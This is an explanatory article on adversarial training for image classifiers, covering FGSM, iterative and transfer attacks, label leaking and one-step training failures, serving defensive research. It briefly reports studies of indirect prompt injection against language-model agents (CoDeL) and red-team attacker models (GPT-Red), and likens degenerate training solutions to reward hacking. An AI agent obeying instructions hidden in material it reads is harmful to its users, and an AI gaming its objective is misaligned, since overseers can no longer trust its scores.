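# Adversarial training with regenerated attacks: ensemble, cascade and PGD methods

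## Adversarial examples and the training loop

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model withstand inputs altered to make it fail. An attack procedure alters the training inputs to raise the model's error, and the model then trains on the altered inputs with their correct labels. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes, though developers have applied similar loops to language models since 2022. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) counts adversarial training among the most promising defences against altered inputs, but notes that it usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs. Variants differ mainly in which model the attacks come from and how often the trainer recomputes them. Ensemble adversarial training takes some of its attacks from other models. Cascade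 adversarial training takes some from an earlier model that already has a defence. PGD (projected gradient descent) training computes a strong attack on the model itself at every step.

### Adversarial examples and the budget

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), the notes of an MIT lecture, gives a typical example in which a classifier labels a photograph of a pig as an airliner after the addition of noise too faint for a person to notice. Random noise rarely has this effect, so the attacker computes the noise from the model.

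The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much the attacker may change an image. In most of this work it is the largest change allowed to any one pixel (the ℓ∞ norm). Pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale is about 0.03 on the 0–1 scale. The budget is a rough proxy for whether a person would still see the same thing. Slightly rotating a picture of a pig changes many pixels by more than ε, but a person still sees a pig. Conversely, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker with a budget above 0.5 on the 0–1 scale can turn any image into a uniform grey, which no classifier could label.

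Linear models show why tiny changes to an input can have a large effect on its classification. A linear classifier multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds the results, and the sign of the total, w·x, decides the class. An attacker who moves every feature by ε in the direction that works against the correct class shifts the total by ε‖w‖₁, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Each pixel contributes little, but an image has hundreds or thousands of pixels and their contributions add up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tried this on a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With ε = 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%. For a linear model, this is exactly the worst attack possible when each feature can change by at most ε. For a neural network it is only an approximation,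 and much of the later work concerns how good that approximation must be for training.

### What the attacker knows, and how to score the defence

A white-box attack uses the target model's weights and gradients. A gradient lists how fast the model's error changes as each number in the input, or each weight, changes. A transfer attack doesn't need the target's weights or gradients. The attacker computes an adversarial example on another model, the source model, and submits it to the target, where it often works too. NIST classes transfer attacks as black-box attacks, along with attacks that only send queries to the target and read its answers. According to NIST, the main reason to study white-box attacks, even though they may be unrealistic, is to test a system against the worst adversary.

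A defended model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is meaningful only for a stated attack and budget. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues tested one adversarially trained network with the same seven-step attack and the same budget of 8, changing only the model used to compute the attacks. The network's clean accuracy was 87.3%. Its robust accuracy was 50.0% against attacks computed on the network itself, 64.2% against attacks computed on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% against attacks computed on a copy with ordinary training.

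Even accuracy measured under a white-box attack is only an upper limit on a model's robust accuracy, since the attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. In their 2021 survey, *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, Bai, Luo and colleagues therefore call for testing with strong attacks that have full knowledge of the model.

*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) reports a small experiment that shows the loss of accuracy NIST mentions. Rivas and Frank trained classifiers to predict from census data whether a person earns over $50,000. The attacker could shift six numeric fields, such as age and weekly hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations. With ordinary training, a logistic regression had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) of 76.5% on clean data and 64.1% under attack. Adversarial training lowered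 the clean score by 2.5 points, to 74.0%, and raised the score under attack by 7.8 points, to 71.9%.

### The objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the model's output for input x gets further from the correct label y. Adversarial training replaces the loss at each input with the worst loss anywhere within the budget around it:

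$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and finds the permitted change δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average over the data (the 𝔼). If training drove this average close to zero, almost no input would have a permitted change that fools the model, whatever method an attacker used to look for one. Minimizing it is therefore a stronger aim than resisting a list of known attacks.

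The order in which the trainer and the attacker move matters. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a tutorial chapter with working code, describes the attacker as moving second, with full knowledge of the weights. If the attacker has to commit first, the trainer can choose weights that resist those attacks, which is far easier for the defender. This is roughly what happens when someone computes a set of attacks once and trains on it.

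In practice, nobody computes the inner maximum exactly for a large network. The trainer runs an attack for a limited number of steps and uses the result, so the model trains against a weaker attack than the formula specifies, sometimes a much weaker one. Rivas and Frank note that their training attack took ten steps of 0.01 from the clean input, so it could move a feature by at most 0.10, although the nominal budget was 0.3. They tested the model with attacks that could use the full budget.

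### The loop

The usual procedure alternates between the two halves:

1. Take a batch of training inputs with their correct labels, perhaps a hundred images.
2. Hold the current weights fixed. For each input, search within the budget for the change that raises the loss most. The standard search is projected gradient descent, which takes several small gradient steps and pulls the result back inside the budget after each.
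3. Hold the altered inputs fixed. Compute how the loss on them changes with the weights, and move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it.
4. Throw the altered inputs away, take the next batch, and attack the new weights.

Step 3 treats the attacked inputs as ordinary data, even though they depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the search has found the true maximum. Many trainers also mix in some clean inputs, which tends to improve clean accuracy a little. Step 2 takes the most computation because every attack step needs a separate gradient. Bai and colleagues report that conventional adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

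The tutorial runs this loop on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.1. After ten passes through the data, a small network with ordinary training had a clean error of 1.1% and an error of 71% under a 20-step attack. The same network trained with the loop had errors of 0.9% and 2.8%. The chapter warns that the improvement in clean error is peculiar to MNIST and that a network easily does well against the attack it trained on. Doubling the number of attack steps raised the error under attack only to 2.9%, and a random starting point made little difference. These results are encouraging, but all the test attacks were similar to the training attack.

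### Fresh and stale attacks

The loop above recomputes the attacks at every batch, which is the usual practice. Each image then gets a new attack once per epoch (one full pass through the training data), always computed against the weights about to be updated. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues were already updating their adversarial examples continually to suit the current model.

The trainer can save compute by attacking the whole training set once at the start of each epoch. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so with batches of 100, the last attacks in the epoch are 599 weight updates old when the model trains on them. A fixed set takes the least compute, because the trainer computes it once against some early version of the model and reuses it until training ends. An attack is fresh if it was computed on the current weights, and stale if it was computed on old weights and reused unchanged.

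This small example, which can be checked by hand, shows the effect of staleness. A linear classifier has two features and predicts +1 when w·x is positive. The only training input is x = (0.6, 0.1), with label +1, and the attacker may move each feature by up to ε = 0.5. The worst attack requires no search because the signs of the weights determine it. It lowers each feature that has a positive weight and raises each feature that has a negative weight, by 0.5 in both cases. Training on an attacked input with label +1 adds a multiple of that input, called the "step" below, to the weights.

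Suppose a classifier starts with weights w = (1, 1) and gives the clean input a score of 0.7, which is correct. The attacker moves the input to (0.1, −0.4), which scores −0.3, and the classifier fails. The trainer saves this attacked input and keeps training on it until the steps add up to 5. The weights become (1, 1) + 5 × (0.1, −0.4) = (1.5, −1.0). The saved attack now scores 0.55 and the clean input scores 0.8, so the training has worked on both inputs. But the second weight has changed sign, so the worst attack now raises the second feature instead of lowering it. This new attack, (0.1, 0.6), scores −0.45. The classifier is slightly easier to fool than before, because a change of 0.32 per feature is now enough, down from 0.35.

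Suppose the trainer trains on the fresh attack instead. A step of 5/3 gives weights of about (1.67, 0). The worst score within the budget is then about 0.17, so no attack within the budget succeeds. A step of 5, the same size as before, overshoots to (2, 2), where the first attack works again, with a score of −0.6.

| Weights | Latest training step | Clean score | Score on first attack (0.1, −0.4) | Score on second attack (0.1, 0.6) | Smallest change per feature that fools it |
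|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | none | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| (1.5, −1.0) | 5 along the first attack | 0.8 | 0.55 | −0.45 | 0.32 |
| (1.67, 0) | then 5/3 along the second | 1.0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| (2, 2) | or 5 along the second | 1.4 | −0.6 | 1.4 | 0.35 |

The classifier with weights (1.67, 0) withstands attack because the second feature, at 0.1, is smaller than the budget, so an attacker can always reverse its sign. The first feature, at 0.6, is larger than the budget and always stays positive. A robust classifier must therefore rely mainly on the first feature and give the second a weight between −1/6 and 1/4 of the first weight. Training on a stale attack moves the second weight through this safe range and out the other side, while the score on the stale attack keeps improving.

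Fresh attacks remove that illusion but do not guarantee progress. The weights (2, 2) point in the same direction as (1, 1), so they give the same predictions on every input, and after two rounds of training the classifier is back where it began. Whether the cycle repeats depends on the step size. If the steps grow along with the weights, to 10 in the next two rounds, the classifier passes through (3, −2) to (4, 4) and the cycle continues. If the step stays at 5, the next round happens to land on (2.5, 0), which is safe. With a fresh attack after every small step from the start, the classifier would have become safe once the steps added up to about 1.8. So frequent regeneration and small steps go together. Large steps can cause trouble beyond this toy case. Balcan and Pukdee (2022) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that when attacker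 and classifier alternate best replies, even a linear classifier may never settle.

Testing against old attacks can overstate robustness on real images too. *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) used DeepFool, a white-box attack, on a CIFAR-10 classifier and fooled it on 99% of images. It then added a fixed set of 50,000 attacked images to the training data and retrained the classifier, which got 90.13% of the attacked test images right. But when DeepFool was run again on the retrained classifier, it still succeeded 99% of the time. DeepFool usually looks for the smallest change that flips the label, with no fixed budget, so it will succeed against almost any model. The retrained classifier may have needed somewhat larger changes, but its 90.13% accuracy on the old attacks did not measure its robustness.

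*CoDeL* (2026) reports a similar pattern for language-model agents facing indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. When the defender trained against a fixed suite of attacks, the attacks' success rate fell from 0.404 to 0.045 within three rounds, leaving little more to learn from them. Against an attacker that kept adapting, the rate fell more slowly, from 0.294 to 0.032 over ten rounds. The final rates are similar, but the first measures success with old attacks and the second with new ones.

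The case for regenerating attacks during training is weaker for transfer attacks. *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019) compared a fixed set of attacks from pre-trained models with an attacker that changed during training. The changing attacker generally gave better white-box accuracy, but neither approach was clearly better against black-box attacks. This is perhaps to be expected, because a transfer attack comes from another model, so a close fit to the defender's latest weights matters less.

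### In what sense this is self-play

Adversarial training resembles self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself at a game such as chess or Go, because both sides' moves come from the same network. The attacker uses the gradient with respect to the input to raise the loss, and the trainer uses the gradient with respect to the weights to lower it. When the weights change, the attack changes too, without anyone designing a new one. Goodfellow and colleagues described the procedure in 2014 as learning to play an adversarial game.

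The resemblance is limited because the attacker usually has no weights of its own, so it learns nothing from one batch to the next. Each attack is a new search, and its strength depends on the number and quality of its steps. The defender does not look ahead either. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that their attack uses only the sign of each gradient, and the sign function is flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot account for how the attack will change when the weights change. Mądry and colleagues warn in their lecture notes against confusing adversarial training with generative adversarial networks, in which two separate networks train against each other. They compare it to data augmentation, which is training on altered copies of the data.

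Some systems use an attacker with trainable weights. The 2019 *Direct Approach* trains a generator network to produce the perturbations while the classifier trains to resist them. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains an attacker and a defender that start from separate reasoning language models. A trained attacker can get better at attacking in general, which a gradient search never does. It can also become too specialised to one defender. Attackers that trained alone did worse against defenders they had not trained against.

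*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) distinguishes three training schemes in control engineering. In an "arms race", each new defender trains only against the latest attacker. In "synthetic self-play", it trains against a pool of every attacker so far. In "self-play", two separate networks train at the same time. The image-classifier loop updates attack and defence together, as in self-play, but trains only against the latest attacks, as in an arms race. The two-feature classifier could therefore go round in a circle, because by the time it reached (2, 2), its training data no longer included the attack that had beaten it at (1, 1). A pool would have prevented this, since any weights that give both attacked inputs a positive score are safe. But with two features the attacker has only four extreme points to choose from, while an MNIST image has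 784 pixels and so up to 2⁷⁸⁴ extreme points, far too many for any pool to cover.

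## 2013–2016: the first training loops, from digits to ImageNet

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and built the earliest adversarial training loop. They trained a small digit classifier on ordinary data mixed with a pool of adversarial examples. They continuously replaced a random part of the pool with new examples, so it always held both fresh and stale attacks.

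Szegedy and colleagues wanted a form of data augmentation that adapts to the model. Ordinary augmentation, such as shifting or distorting the training images, draws its changes from the same distribution throughout training. They compared their scheme to hard-negative mining, a computer vision practice in which the trainer finds the examples that the model gets wrong and gives them more weight in the next round.

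Their attack looked for the smallest change r (in Euclidean distance) that makes the network output a chosen wrong label, while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Nobody can solve this exactly for a neural network, so they approximated it by minimizing c|r| plus the network's loss on the wrong label, where the constant c weights the size of the change. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimization algorithm that takes many steps and needs gradients throughout, and they also had to search for a suitable c. Goodfellow and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2013 paper, later wrote that the amount of computation this inner search required had made training on adversarial examples impractical and had limited the experiments.

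On MNIST, a network with two hidden layers of 100 units reached a test error below 1.2% when adversarial examples were added to its training data. A network of the same size had an error of 1.6% with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and about 1.3% with dropout (switching off random units during training). All three errors are on clean images. Szegedy and colleagues hoped to improve ordinary accuracy, and they did not report the adversarially trained network's error under new attacks.

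The improvement appeared only when they attacked the outputs of each layer as well as the image, with a separate pool for each layer, and the higher layers seemed to matter most. Goodfellow and colleagues had less success attacking hidden layers. When a network's hidden units have no upper limit, training can make their values so large that a change of fixed size no longer matters. They usually found it better to attack the input, and most later work on images does the same.

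### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the L-BFGS search with a single gradient computation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It starts from a linear approximation of the loss around the clean image. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For a small change δ,

$$L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \;\approx\; L(\theta,\, x,\, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

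The attacker cannot affect the first term on the right, so the best attack makes the sum as large as possible. Under the ℓ∞ budget, each pixel has its own limit of ε, and what the attacker does to one pixel doesn't restrict any other. The attacker can therefore maximize each product gᵢδᵢ separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = +ε, and if gᵢ is negative, it is −ε. Either way the pixel adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss. The size of gᵢ affects how much the attacker gains from the pixel but not what the attacker should do to it, so the best step uses only the sign:

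$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,\, x,\, y)\big)$$

Suppose an image has three pixels with gradients 3, −1 and 0.5, and ε is 0.1. The sign step changes the pixels by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1, and raises the approximate loss by 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.45. A step along the gradient itself, scaled so that its largest entry is 0.1, changes them by about +0.1, −0.033 and +0.017. It raises the approximate loss by only 0.34, because it changes the second and third pixels by much less than ε allows.

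The best step depends on how the size of the change is limited. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) work through the common cases in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*. If the limit is on the Euclidean length of the change, the best step points along the gradient. If it is on the sum of the absolute changes, the best step changes only the pixel with the largest gradient. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, used the second attack to make an MNIST classifier fail by changing a single pixel.

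For logistic regression, FGSM is exact, because the score is linear in the pixels. With labels y = ±1, the loss on an input is ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))), where b is a constant offset. The loss always rises when y(w·x + b) falls, and the sign step lowers that quantity by ε‖w‖₁, the most the budget allows. The worst loss within the budget is

$$\ln\!\big(1 + \exp(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w\cdot x + b))\big)$$

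A trainer can minimize this expression without running an attack. It resembles L¹ weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss, but here the penalty is inside the exponential and fades once the model classifies an input with a wide margin. In neural networks trained on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well, whereas L¹ weight decay on the first layer left the network stuck at a training error above 5%, even with a coefficient of 0.0025.

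A neural network's gradient changes as the image changes, but FGSM computes it only once, at the clean image, and then moves the full distance. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this would usually be good enough, because designers choose nearly linear units to make networks easy to train. They tested the attack on a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

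### Training on FGSM examples

With an attack this cheap, Goodfellow and colleagues could compute new adversarial examples at every training step. Their objective combined the loss on the clean image with the loss on the attacked one:

$$\tilde L(\theta, x, y) = \alpha\, L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, L\big(\theta,\; x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)),\; y\big)$$

They set α to 0.5, so both halves counted equally. This was their first guess, and it worked well enough that they tried no other value. They continually updated the adversarial examples "to make them resist the current version of the model".

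Adversarial training lowered the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Attacks computed on the original network gave an error of 19.6% on the trained one, and attacks computed on the trained network gave an error of 40.9% on the original. A white-box attacker can also use attacks computed on other models, so the trained network's worst-case error was at least 19.6%. Because this is higher than 17.9%, FGSM on the trained network's own gradients must have missed some adversarial examples that the transferred attacks found. The trained network was also still overconfident, with an average confidence of 81.4% on the attacked images it misclassified.

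The error on clean images fell as well, from 0.94% to 0.84%. Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted and had an error of 1.14%. With it, the error on clean validation images levelled off while the error on attacked ones did not, so they used the attacked images to decide when to stop training. The average clean error over five runs was 0.782%. This was the best published result for methods that ignore how the pixels are arranged, although it was statistically indistinguishable from an earlier 0.79%.

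Training on random noise gave little protection against FGSM. Networks trained with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel still had an error of 86.2% on FGSM examples, and those trained with uniform noise between −ε and ε had an error of 90.4%. In a linear model, random changes mostly cancel out. If all 784 weights of an MNIST classifier have the same size, a typical random ±ε pattern shifts the score by about √784 = 28 times what one pixel contributes, while FGSM's sign step shifts it by 784 times. Noise training therefore almost never produces an input as hard as the one FGSM produces in a single step.

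### The min-max objective, and tests with other attacks

In late 2015, Huang and colleagues and Shaham and colleagues both presented adversarial training as the min-max problem that is now its standard definition. Bai and colleagues credit Huang's group with defining it first, but Huang and colleagues note that Goodfellow's group had already discussed a min-max formulation, mainly for its regularizing effect on logistic regression. Both methods drop the clean-input term from the objective and train only on attacked inputs. Shaham and colleagues take one gradient step for the attack and one for the weights, so they expected training to take about twice as long as usual.

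Both groups also tested their networks on old and new attacks. Shaham and colleagues collected 1,203 attacked MNIST images that their original network always got wrong. After retraining with ℓ∞ attacks, the network got 79.96% of them right. They then computed new FGSM attacks against each network and found the retrained one harder to fool.

Huang and colleagues found that accuracy under attack depended heavily on which network the attacks were computed on. They trained a small MNIST network with Goodfellow's method, and it scored 97.2% on a fixed set of attacks computed on an ordinary network. When they recomputed the same kind of attack on the trained network itself, accuracy fell to 84.4%. Their own training method scored 97.4% on the fixed set and 86.7% on the recomputed attacks. Both methods look robust on the fixed set, where they differ by only 0.2 points. Part of the 2.3-point lead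 on recomputed attacks may come from the test, since they trained their method with a Euclidean budget and these attacks used one too.

Testing a defence with new attacks of the same kind can still overstate its robustness if a different search would find more adversarial examples. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) pointed out that Goodfellow's group had tested their trained network only with their own attack. Bastani's group built an alternative that uses linear programming to search the region around an image where the network is exactly linear. On a standard MNIST network with a perturbation budget of 20 on the 0–255 scale, the new search found adversarial examples for 7.15% of test images, compared with 1.32% for L-BFGS and one image in 10,000 for FGSM.

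They then retrained the network in two rounds, computing new attacks each round. Training with L-BFGS attacks lowered the rate from 1.32% to 0.99% as measured by L-BFGS, but only from 7.15% to 6.97% as measured by the stronger search. Training with the stronger search lowered the latter rate to 5.03%. Bastani and colleagues concluded that the network trained with L-BFGS attacks had overfitted to L-BFGS. Regenerating the attacks had not prevented this, because every round used the same weak search. On the harder images of CIFAR-10, one round of retraining with the stronger search lowered the rate only from 61.5% to 59.6%.

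*DeepFool* (2015), which introduced the attack of that name, reports that some further training on FGSM examples made networks less robust, while training on DeepFool's much smaller changes made them more robust. The paper attributes this to the size of the FGSM changes, which can be far larger than needed to fool the network. The result doesn't directly contradict Goodfellow's 17.9%, which counts errors at one fixed, large budget. DeepFool has no fixed budget, so a network could improve on one measure and get worse on the other.

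### ImageNet

All these experiments used small images. ImageNet, with over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, was the obvious next step, and Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) took it in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They trained Inception v3, one of Google's image classifiers, on 50 machines for about 150,000 steps. At each step, each machine did the following:

1. Read a batch of 32 images.
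2. Attack 16 of them, using the current state of the network.
3. Put the attacked versions in place of the originals, so that the batch holds 16 attacked and 16 clean images.
4. Update the weights, with each attacked image counting 0.3 times as much as a clean one.

The attacked images thus made up half the batch but only about 23% of the loss (4.8 parts out of 20.8), compared with half the loss in the MNIST experiments. Mixing clean and attacked images in one batch was important for batch normalization, which rescales the network's internal values using averages over the batch. Kurakin and colleagues also tried other proportions. Attacking all 32 images instead of 16 raised accuracy under the strongest attack by only 0.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points.

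They chose the budget ε at random for each image, between 0 and 16 on the 0–255 scale, with small values more likely, because a network trained with one fixed ε became robust only to that value. They trained on clean images alone for the first 10,000 steps, mostly for convenience, so that many experiments could start from the same partly trained network. Delaying adversarial training much longer reduced accuracy under large attacks by up to 4%.

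For the attack they chose a variant of FGSM called the one-step least-likely-class method, or Step-LL. FGSM moves the image away from its true label. Step-LL moves it towards the class that the network considers least likely, y_LL:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,\, x,\, y_{LL})\big)$$

The minus sign appears because the attacker now wants to lower the loss for the target label. The attack still needs one gradient but doesn't use the true label.

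The network did very well against the attack it trained on. The table compares its top-1 accuracy (the share of images whose top prediction is correct) at ε = 16 with that of the same network with ordinary training. Both iterative attacks take 20 steps at this budget and change each pixel by 1 per step. The basic version repeats FGSM, and the other repeats Step-LL.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Step-LL training |
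|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Step-LL | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Basic iterative | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The training raised accuracy on Step-LL images from 29.5% to 73.9% and lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.8 points. It gave almost no protection against iterative attacks. Accuracy was 1.5% under the iterative least-likely-class attack, and the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one under the basic iterative attack. The training helped only a little at smaller perturbation budgets. At ε = 2, the adversarially trained network classified 29.1% of the iterative least-likely-class images correctly, compared with 23.3% for the ordinary one.

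Adversarial training improved clean accuracy on MNIST but not on ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that it acts as a regularizer, which helps when a model has too few examples and overfits. ImageNet models of that period still made many errors on their training data, so they had less to gain. In larger models, with twice as many filters in each layer, accuracy under one-step attacks came close to clean accuracy, but accuracy under iterative attacks remained far below it.

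### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues preferred Step-LL because training with FGSM had produced an impossible-looking result. The FGSM-trained network was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones:

| Attack used in training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Step-LL | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

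FGSM raised accuracy by 12 points, an effect Kurakin and colleagues called label leaking. FGSM computes its step from the true label, and the step is so simple and regular that the network can learn to recognize it and infer the label. They count a label as leaked when the network classifies an attacked image correctly if the attack used the true label, but incorrectly if it did not. The effect disappeared with one-step attacks that don't use the true label. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their results are more varied and harder to recognize.

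"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" reports that the MNIST network from 2014 also leaked labels, at most 79 out of 10,000. The attacks caused far more errors than that, which explains why nobody had noticed the leaking.

To fix this, they kept the true label out of the attack. For testing, they recommended replacing it with the network's top prediction, but this did not work well for training. After 90,000 steps, a network trained that way was 40.0% accurate against FGSM attacks at ε = 16, hardly better than the 36.7% of a network with no adversarial training. Training with Step-LL gave 72.2%, and training with attacks that moved towards a randomly chosen class gave 72.5%. Random noise again failed, with accuracies of about 32%.

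Later papers questioned both the explanation and the choice of attack. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) found label leaking on CIFAR-10 in networks trained only with Step-LL, which had never seen a true label encoded in an attack. It compared the gradients at the clean image and the FGSM image. In trained networks the two quickly became unrelated as ε grew, and for ε between about 1 and 3 they were slightly opposed. Where they are opposed, moving further along the original direction lowers the loss, so the perturbation helps the network. On this account, label leaking does not require the network to recognize a pattern, and any one-step training can produce it, whichever label the attack uses. Both explanations could be true, but the second also accounts for the failure against iterative attacks, which recompute the gradient after each step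 and can change direction.

*Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) went back to FGSM because, in its tests, FGSM was a stronger attack than Step-LL on an ordinary network and on networks trained with either method. The ImageNet figures don't support this as a general rule, since FGSM gave the ordinary Inception network an error of 63–69% and Step-LL gave it 69–73%.

### Iterative training and transfer attacks

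Since iterative attacks defeated the network, Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on them. They reported that this took a lot of computation, significantly reduced clean accuracy, and did not make the network robust. They thought much larger models might be necessary. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues succeeded in training networks to resist iterative attacks on the smaller images of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

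One-step training might still be enough in practice against transfer attacks. Szegedy's group had already found in 2013 that these attacks were unreliable. They computed adversarial examples on one MNIST network and tested them on others. The examples fooled a network of a different size, trained on the same images, 26.2% of the time, and a network trained on different images only 5.9% of the time. When they increased the average change from 0.06 to 0.1, the rates rose to 98% and 43%. Random noise of that size produced an error rate below 3%.

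Kurakin and colleagues also measured transfer on ImageNet at ε = 16, counting only attacks that had fooled the source model. Between two copies of Inception v3 with different random starting weights, 56–58% of FGSM attacks transferred. The rate was 41–46% for the basic iterative attack and 13–15% for the iterative least-likely-class attack, although the latter fooled its source model more than 99% of the time. The researchers suggested that iterative attacks may be fitted too closely to the source model's weights.

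They therefore expected a network with one-step training to have "indirect robustness" against attackers without access to its weights, because the attacks it could not withstand rarely transferred and it had learned to withstand the ones that did. But they had measured transfer rates only between models with ordinary training. The 2014 MNIST network was already evidence against this expectation, since it did worse on attacks generated with its undefended predecessor than on attacks generated with its own weights. Experiments in 2017 disproved the expectation.

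## 2017: the failure of one-step training, and ensemble adversarial training

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) tested the prediction by Kurakin and colleagues on the same Inception v3 network and found it wrong. They also applied the same Step-LL training to a second classifier, Inception ResNet v2. They then attacked each network with two sets of Step-LL images, one computed on the network itself and the other on Inception v4, a related network with ordinary training. The table shows the share of 10,000 test images that each network misclassified at a budget of 16.

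| Network under attack | Attack computed on the network itself | Attack computed on Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary training | 69.6% | 43.8% |
| Inception v3, Step-LL training | 26.6% | 36.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary training | 50.7% | 38.0% |
| Inception ResNet v2, Step-LL training | 21.4% | 31.0% |

Attacks computed with a network's own weights should be stronger than attacks transferred from another network, and for the ordinary networks they clearly are. For the networks trained with Step-LL, the transferred attacks are stronger. The defended Inception v3 misclassifies 22.0% of clean images. An attack computed from its own gradient lowers its accuracy by less than 5 points, while the transferred attack lowers it by 14. Tramèr and colleagues advise researchers to test every defence with both white-box and transfer attacks.

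### Two ways to reach a low training loss

In the min-max objective, one-step training puts the output of FGSM or Step-LL, written x₁ here, in place of the worst input within the budget. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a flexible enough network can make the loss at x₁ small in two very different ways. In the first, the network really is robust, and the loss is small everywhere within the budget:

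$$L(\theta, x_1, y) \;\approx\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\approx\; 0$$

In the second, harmful inputs still exist, but the one-step attack fails to find them:

$$L(\theta, x_1, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

They call the second solution degenerate. The loss curves so sharply close to each image that the gradient there is a poor predictor of the loss further away. They compare this solution to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in ways its designers did not intend.

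A made-up example with one pixel shows how this can happen. Suppose the attacker may change the pixel by any t between −0.1 and 0.1. The loss is 0.1 − t when t is negative, and 0.1 − t + 200t² when t is positive. At the clean image the slope is −1, so FGSM lowers the pixel by the full 0.1 and reaches a loss of 0.2. Raising the pixel by 0.1 would have produced a loss of 2.0. In that direction the loss falls slightly until t reaches 0.0025 and then rises, but FGSM misses the rise because it uses only the slope at the clean image.

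Regenerating the attack doesn't help here, because FGSM recomputed against these weights still lowers the pixel and produces a loss of only 0.2, so training changes the weights little. The weights determine both how well the network classifies an attacked image and how strong the attack is, so the training loss can fall because the network classifies better or because the attack gets weaker. The network can't weaken a stale attack, but it can learn to classify that one attack correctly while new ones still succeed.

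### Measuring the effect

The argument shows that a degenerate solution exists, but not that training finds it. To check whether training had led Inception v3 to such a solution, Tramèr and colleagues compared the loss from Step-LL with the loss from a strong iterative attack on 1,000 test images. Step-LL reached an average of 19% of the iterative attack's loss on the ordinary network, but only 7% on the network trained with Step-LL. For Inception ResNet v2, the ratio fell from 17% to 8%. The iterative attack may also miss the maximum loss, so Step-LL's share of the true maximum may be even lower. Tramèr and colleagues considered 19% good enough to make Step-LL a reasonable training attack, although it means that Step-LL misses most of the available loss even on the ordinary network.

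They also measured the cosine similarity between the two perturbations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. It fell from 0.13 on the ordinary Inception v3 to 0.02 on the defended one, so Step-LL and the iterative attack changed the image in almost unrelated ways.

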